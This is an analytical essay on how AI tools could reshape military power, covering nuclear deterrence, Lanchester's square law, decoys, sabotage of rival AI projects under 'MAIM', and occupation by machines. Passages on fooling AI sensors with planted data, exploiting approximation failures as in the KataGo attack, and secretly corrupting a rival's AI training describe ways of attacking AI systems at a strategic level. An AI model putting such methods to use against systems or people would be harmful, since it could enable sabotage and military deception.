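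Narrow AI tools have advanced suddenly before. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Generous, Cook and Pruet calculate in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that, at the rate of progress from 1994 to 2016, predictions for the hardest proteins would not have reached AlphaFold's accuracy until the 2070s. Submarines take much longer to change than software. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. But submarine crews, unlike proteins, try to avoid detection, and a navy that suspected its submarines were visible could change their routes long before it had new submarines.

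Generous and colleagues, who work with the Los Alamos laboratory, propose preparing several very different means of retaliation so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They acknowledge that this could start an arms race.

### Acting on a false fear

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Many measures that protect a nuclear force also make accidents more likely. Trucks carrying nuclear weapons crash more often when they drive faster, and officers with authority to launch on their own might use it by mistake.

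Horowitz expects states that trust their second-strike capability to be more careful about putting AI into their nuclear systems. States that doubt it may be tempted to automate their early warning, although there are no real nuclear attacks for a program to learn from. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. If a government that feared losing its arsenal relied on software to respond faster, there might be no one in a position to make that judgement.

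### Large and small arsenals

A lead in AI would probably not threaten every nuclear state equally. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even general AI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* presents a less confident view. In its forecast, China keeps its deterrent because it has advanced AI of its own, while Russia, which has a huge arsenal but very little AI, could eventually fall too far behind to compete. Small nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

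North Korea's intercontinental missiles look especially exposed. If the country has only ten launchers for them, defences that stopped nine missiles in ten would reduce the success rate an attacker needs from 99.5 to 95 per cent. That is still very difficult, but no longer absurd. AI tools might therefore remove North Korea's ability to strike American cities well before they removed its ability to devastate South Korea. Washington might then be more willing to fight than Seoul, because most of the retaliation would fall on South Korea.

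Even a nuclear force that survives protects only what its owner would plausibly risk nuclear war to defend. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet cannot force it to yield on matters it considers vital. Nuclear weapons help much less when the stakes are lower. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country far ahead in AI could win wars fought through allies or over distant territory while leaving its rivals' nuclear arsenals intact. They argue that if China had that lead, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

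## Other ways a weaker state could answer superior AI tools

Most states have no nuclear weapons, and those that do cannot rely on them in lesser disputes. A state facing superior AI tools would therefore need other ways to respond. It could outnumber the opponent's machines, mislead its sensors, or try to stop it from building the tools.

### Four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a study for RAND, an American research institute, divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against dispersed command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It assumes that neither side has a monopoly on advanced AI, so its findings apply better to a state whose tools are somewhat worse than its opponent's than to a state with none.

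They advise the US military to use AI for mass, deception, "mission command" and cyber resilience. Weaker sides have long relied on some of these methods. Iraqi insurgents, for example, laid large numbers of cheap bombs, hid among civilians and worked in small cells. These methods will give weaker opponents less of an advantage if the strongest military adopts similar ones.

Under mission command, senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to reach them. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, Burdette and colleagues expect AI to favour neither a single machine general nor swarms that decide everything for themselves. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other does not, and faster thinking does not remove that gap. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data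 Management*, propose using AI to condense the reports going up the chain of command and the guidance coming down.

Dispersed command would help a weak state survive attacks on its leaders and radio links, if its rulers trusted their officers enough to allow it.

Attackers on computer networks currently have the easier job because they need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders must protect everything. Burdette and colleagues think AI could reverse this by writing code with far fewer flaws, although the AI systems guarding a network would also be new targets. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that much depends on who has access to the advances, what they cost and how far the best tools are ahead of the rest. A weak state often runs old software that it cannot easily replace, and an opponent with the best tool for finding flaws could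 exploit that software before it is replaced. The state's safest defence may be to keep important equipment off networks.

### Why numbers count twice

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers and quality combine in a battle. Suppose one side has A units, each destroying enemy units at a rate a, and the other has B units with a rate b. If everyone can shoot at everyone, the losses are

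dB/dt = −aA and dA/dt = −bB.

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side that starts with the larger of aA² and bB² wins. A force's strength is the quality of its units times the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and takes longer to wear down. Five times as many units therefore offset a 25-fold advantage in quality.

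ScienceBlog gives an example from the RAND study. In 1945 the German Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang, but three times as many Mustangs could have matched it. Burdette and colleagues suggest that nine to one is about the best any side can hope for against a capable opponent. ScienceBlog describes a hypothetical fight between 300 autonomous jets with that advantage and 950 cheaper drones. The square law gives the following results if they fight to the end.

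| Drones | How they arrive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | All together | Drones win, with 304 left |
| 900 | All together | Both sides wiped out |
| 600 | All together | Jets win, with 224 left |
| 950 | Two groups of 475 | Jets win, with 200 left |
| 950 | Ten groups of 95 | Jets win, with 283 left |

Making up for lower quality with greater numbers used to be expensive. Robotic aircraft make it cheaper because they need no cockpit or pilot training, and their owners can store them for years like missiles. The RAND study estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie, so the 950 drones would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. A side that bought the drones could offset a 22-fold advantage in quality for the same money.

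The square law fails if only some units can fight at once. In a narrow pass, the soldiers at the back only replace losses at the front, so strength rises in proportion to numbers. US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* notes that before modern firepower, a force twice as large was only twice as powerful. The same applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger hidden force also gives enemy shells more to hit. A large force also wastes its numbers if it arrives in small groups, as the table shows.

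Numbers also don't help if the cheap weapon cannot hurt the expensive one. At 73 Easting, American crews could hit Iraqi tanks whose crews could not see them through the sandstorm. If strength is quality times the square of numbers, 950 drones that never get within range have a strength of zero. Identical drones may also all fail at once if the enemy finds a way to jam them.

Missile battles at sea need a different model, Hughes's salvo equations, which subtract the missiles that the defences stop and calculate damage from the rest. A salvo does no damage if the defences can stop all of it, but a slightly larger one may sink a ship.

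*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that militaries can build cheap, effective drones from commercial parts and fairly simple AI models, so a weaker state would not need the most advanced AI. It describes this as particularly dangerous for the United States, which has spent heavily on aircraft carriers and advanced fighters. But the United States can buy cheap drones too. If both sides bought the same drones and one spent twice as much, it would be four times as strong under the square law. Cheap drones therefore help a poorer state only while its opponent keeps buying expensive weapons instead, or cannot get its own drones to the battle.

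### Decoys and false data

Christian Brose, head of strategy at the arms company Anduril, has predicted that advances in sensors will leave armies "nowhere to hide". In *Hyperwar*, Scharre also expects AI to make forces harder to hide, but he thinks camouflage and decoys will become more valuable as a result.

Geist, who later worked on the RAND study, thinks AI may help the hiding side more. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) point out in *Military Deception* that a deceiver knows the truth. An army can record its own vehicles as often as it likes and use the data to design convincing fakes. Its opponent has to learn from whatever data it can collect, some of which the army may have planted.

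Deception has also been amateurish until now. British planners in the Second World War worked "in the manner of college students perpetrating a hoax", yet they persuaded the Germans to expect the Allied landing at Calais instead of in Normandy. Geist and Blumenthal imagine a "fog of war machine" that would plan such tricks systematically. It could place decoys, generate false radio traffic and choose when to move real forces. An army could leave its tanks visible as long as the enemy could not tell which of many conflicting signals to believe. It could also add artificial oddities to its real signals, so the enemy never got clean examples for training its software.

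According to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026), developers have already begun quickly adapting generative AI to fake text and audio communications, among other things.

The searching side has to combine data from many sensors into one picture. Burdette and colleagues point out that this problem is "NP-hard", meaning no known method is sure to find the exact answer in a reasonable time once the problem gets large. That alone does not protect the hider, because approximate answers may be good enough. Planning delivery routes is also NP-hard, and delivery companies manage well with approximations. Geist and Blumenthal argue more convincingly that approximations sometimes go wrong and a deceiver could look for the cases where they do, much as the attacking program did against KataGo. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) had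 already warned that an enemy could use false information to produce errors that it could partly predict.

Decoys help more when they are harder to tell from real launchers. Suppose a state has 20 launchers and 180 decoys, and an attacker has 100 missiles that never miss. If the attacker cannot tell launchers from decoys, it will destroy about 10 launchers. If the attacker has software that can rule out half of the decoys, it will destroy about 18, and the state would need 360 decoys to bring its losses back down to 10. That many decoys are affordable if they are inflatable trucks, but less so if they also have to drive, give off heat and use a radio.

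The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* describes AI as excellent at finding things in clutter but easy to fool. This gives a weaker state many opportunities to use deception, though the stronger side can use it too. Geist and Blumenthal accept that deception does nothing against the weapons that do hit, and that it will help attackers in some wars and defenders in others. They also expect deception to make governments more nervous, because a state that knows it can be fooled cannot fully trust even an honest inspection.

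### Threatening to sabotage the project

A state might also try to stop a rival's AI lead before it becomes dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will sabotage any rival project that looks likely to produce superintelligence, and that knowing this will deter them from racing for a monopoly. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

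A state would escalate its sabotage in steps, first spying on the project, then secretly corrupting its training, then openly launching cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power. Bombing the data centre would come near the end. The owner could bury it to protect against bombing, but hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

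Critics doubt that anyone could tell when to attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that AI improves gradually and across many skills at once. A model built to be better at programming will also be better at AI research, so there may be no clear threshold for an attack. Sabotage would also probably only delay a project, since developers can resume from an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. A government that expected to dominate the world might accept such a delay.

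In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add that a government would lose its project whether it gave in to the threat or suffered the attack, so it might as well continue. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that the threat also requires projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI, but not so secure that rival states cannot watch and sabotage them.

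*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that threats can work without an exact line. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has shut down its power grid. The paper also argues that sabotage is useful even if a determined rival keeps going, because the rival must spend money on protection and will find the riskiest methods less attractive. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to gain time, but a less convincing one for using it to keep the peace, since *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that better chips and algorithms would probably make it temporary.

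Sabotage works less well against narrow tools than against superintelligence. A program that recognises missile launchers needs much less computing power, resembles many civilian programs and is easy to copy once it is finished. A weaker state would be more likely to succeed by attacking the sensors, communications and data centres that the tools need to operate. According to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), Iran listed Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, alongside Boeing and Palantir, among the companies it considered viable military targets in the Gulf.

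An open attack of this kind could start a war that the weaker state would lose. Covert sabotage is safer, but Russia's campaign in Europe suggests that small attacks seldom change a government's policy. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a state such as Russia, with a weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stopping or stealing the leader's models.

### Reassuring the weaker side

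In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could avoid provoking such a war. Rivals might attack because they fear that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, even if it never does. Washington would have to convince them that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival.

An aggressive government can make the same promise as a peaceful one, so rivals have little reason to believe it. Giving something up in advance does not help much either. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a peaceful American government, and 60 to an aggressive one that plans to dominate its rivals later. Both would give up 8 to look peaceful, so the sacrifice proves nothing. A deposit that Washington lost only if it attacked would work better, but it would have to be worth more than the extra 50 that the aggressive government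 expects to gain. If AI made the United States overwhelmingly rich and powerful, the threat of losing even a very large deposit might not deter it. A peaceful government could also change its mind or lose the next election.

The United States could instead build AI systems that lacked the dangerous abilities or would not use them. Rivals would then need to verify that the known systems were as described and that no secret ones existed. Even verification might not be enough, because a system built for ordinary science could help invent a weapon.

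Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible and may expect any lead to be temporary. Washington would then only have to make war look like the worse gamble. Restraint should also be easier to verify for some narrow tools, because a rival can count interceptors but not improvements in software. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit interceptors in 1972 so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

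A weaker state can ask for such restraint but cannot impose it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining mutual restraint with resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, which a weaker state could work on without anyone's permission.

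### Many tools at once

An opponent can get around a single tool by switching to methods it doesn't cover, but a large set of tools might cover those too. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute described how many separate AI services could together provide flexible general intelligence. Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* likewise suggests combining tools into systems that are general and powerful as a whole but stay under human control. A state with such a system could hunt for insurgents, track launchers, guard ships, trace saboteurs and expose propaganda at the same time.

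If a stronger state using AI tools had an 80 per cent chance of closing each of the five routes around its military superiority, and the chances were independent, it would close all five only 33 per cent of the time. But many weak states have fewer than five routes, and a state with only two would lose both 64 per cent of the time. The routes are also not independent, because insurgents, mobile launchers and saboteurs all depend on concealment. One large advance in detection could expose all of them.

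Pressure on trade and politics depends less on concealment, and better sensors do not by themselves reassure insurers or voters. AI tools are therefore more likely to reduce a weak state's options than to eliminate them. The remaining options might only let it harm its opponent, which would not save its government if the opponent was willing to accept the harm.

### Occupation by machine

Cheap autonomous forces could weaken one of the main protections of weak states, the losses they can inflict on an occupier. Machines could patrol roads, search buildings and guard convoys. If Mack is right about why strong states give up, an occupier that lost mostly robots could stay much longer.

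The stronger state would still have to know whom to fight. In *AI and Irregular Warfare*, Egel, Robinson and colleagues (2019) expected AI to change irregular wars only gradually, because these wars depend on understanding people and the data are often scarce, corrupted or false. They doubted that AI could interpret a society within the next decade. That doubt looks weaker now that AI models can translate and summarise conversations in many languages. But Hamas's deception of Israeli eavesdroppers before the 2023 attack suggests that their point about false data still holds.

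Robots could protect informers like those who helped the Americans in Iraq, but people would still have to be willing to inform. Egel and colleagues also expect armed groups to get AI weapons of their own, which would make it easier for them to attack the local police and officials an occupier needs.

These answers are weakest against an occupier that wants land or minerals and does not care about the population. Such an occupier could use cameras, drones and checkpoints to confine everyone, without identifying the insurgents. Nineteenth-century armies often won by brutality, and an army that used machines in place of soldiers would have fewer people who might refuse orders or tell those at home what they had seen. Other states might object, but the people under occupation would have few ways to resist.

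### Weapons research that outruns the response

Hendrycks and Khoja think the greatest advantage of superior AI would be developing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else. A weaker state might counter one weapon only to face the next. Their argument is about superintelligence, but narrow tools for designing materials, aircraft or software could create a smaller version of the same problem.

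Faster design shortens only part of the time needed to field a weapon. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years, four of them for design. Tools that made design ten times faster would reduce the total only to 6.4 years, because people would still have to test the weapon, build factories and train crews. The saving would be much larger for weapons that consist mostly of software.

An article in Lawfare argues that leads in weapons have usually been temporary, and that AI capabilities will spread even faster because digital technology is easy to copy. This favors China, which has the industry to copy most things. A poor state may have to find a cheap countermeasure instead. That can happen quickly, as when Iraqi bomb makers got around American jammers, but they had years to experiment. A state would have no time to respond if a new weapon won the war in the first two weeks.

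### How quickly people can adapt

The stronger side has to adapt too, because its opponent will keep changing its methods. Suppose each change defeats a tool until its owner repairs it. If the opponent changes its methods every T weeks and the repair takes R weeks, the tool works for

1 − R/T

of the time, or never if R is longer than T. Against an opponent that changes every eight weeks, a tool whose repairs take twelve weeks would never work. It would work half the time if they took four weeks, and 88 per cent of the time if they took one.

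To fix a failing AI tool, an army must notice the failure, find its cause, collect new examples, retrain the software and persuade commanders to accept the change. KataGo's developer needed about five months to block the original ring attack, even with complete records of the games. An army would usually know much less about why its tool had failed.

A general AI could do much of this work in hours. It could also question the task, for example by advising a navy to protect tankers if searching for launchers was not reopening a strait. A narrow tool for finding launchers would continue until a person decided that something else mattered more.

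But some delays would remain. A general AI cannot learn what an enemy has successfully hidden, and it would have to wait for factories to build new vehicles or interceptors. A commander would also have to be willing to take its advice, and the Israeli officers who dismissed their own analyst's warning before the 7 October attack might have dismissed one from an AI too.

A weaker state without general AI also adapts at human speed, because its people have to notice problems, debate changes and retrain. The people directing narrow tools therefore only need to fix them faster than their opponent can change its methods. That should be feasible against a regular army that takes years to replace its equipment, but it is much harder against small groups that can buy what they need in a shop.
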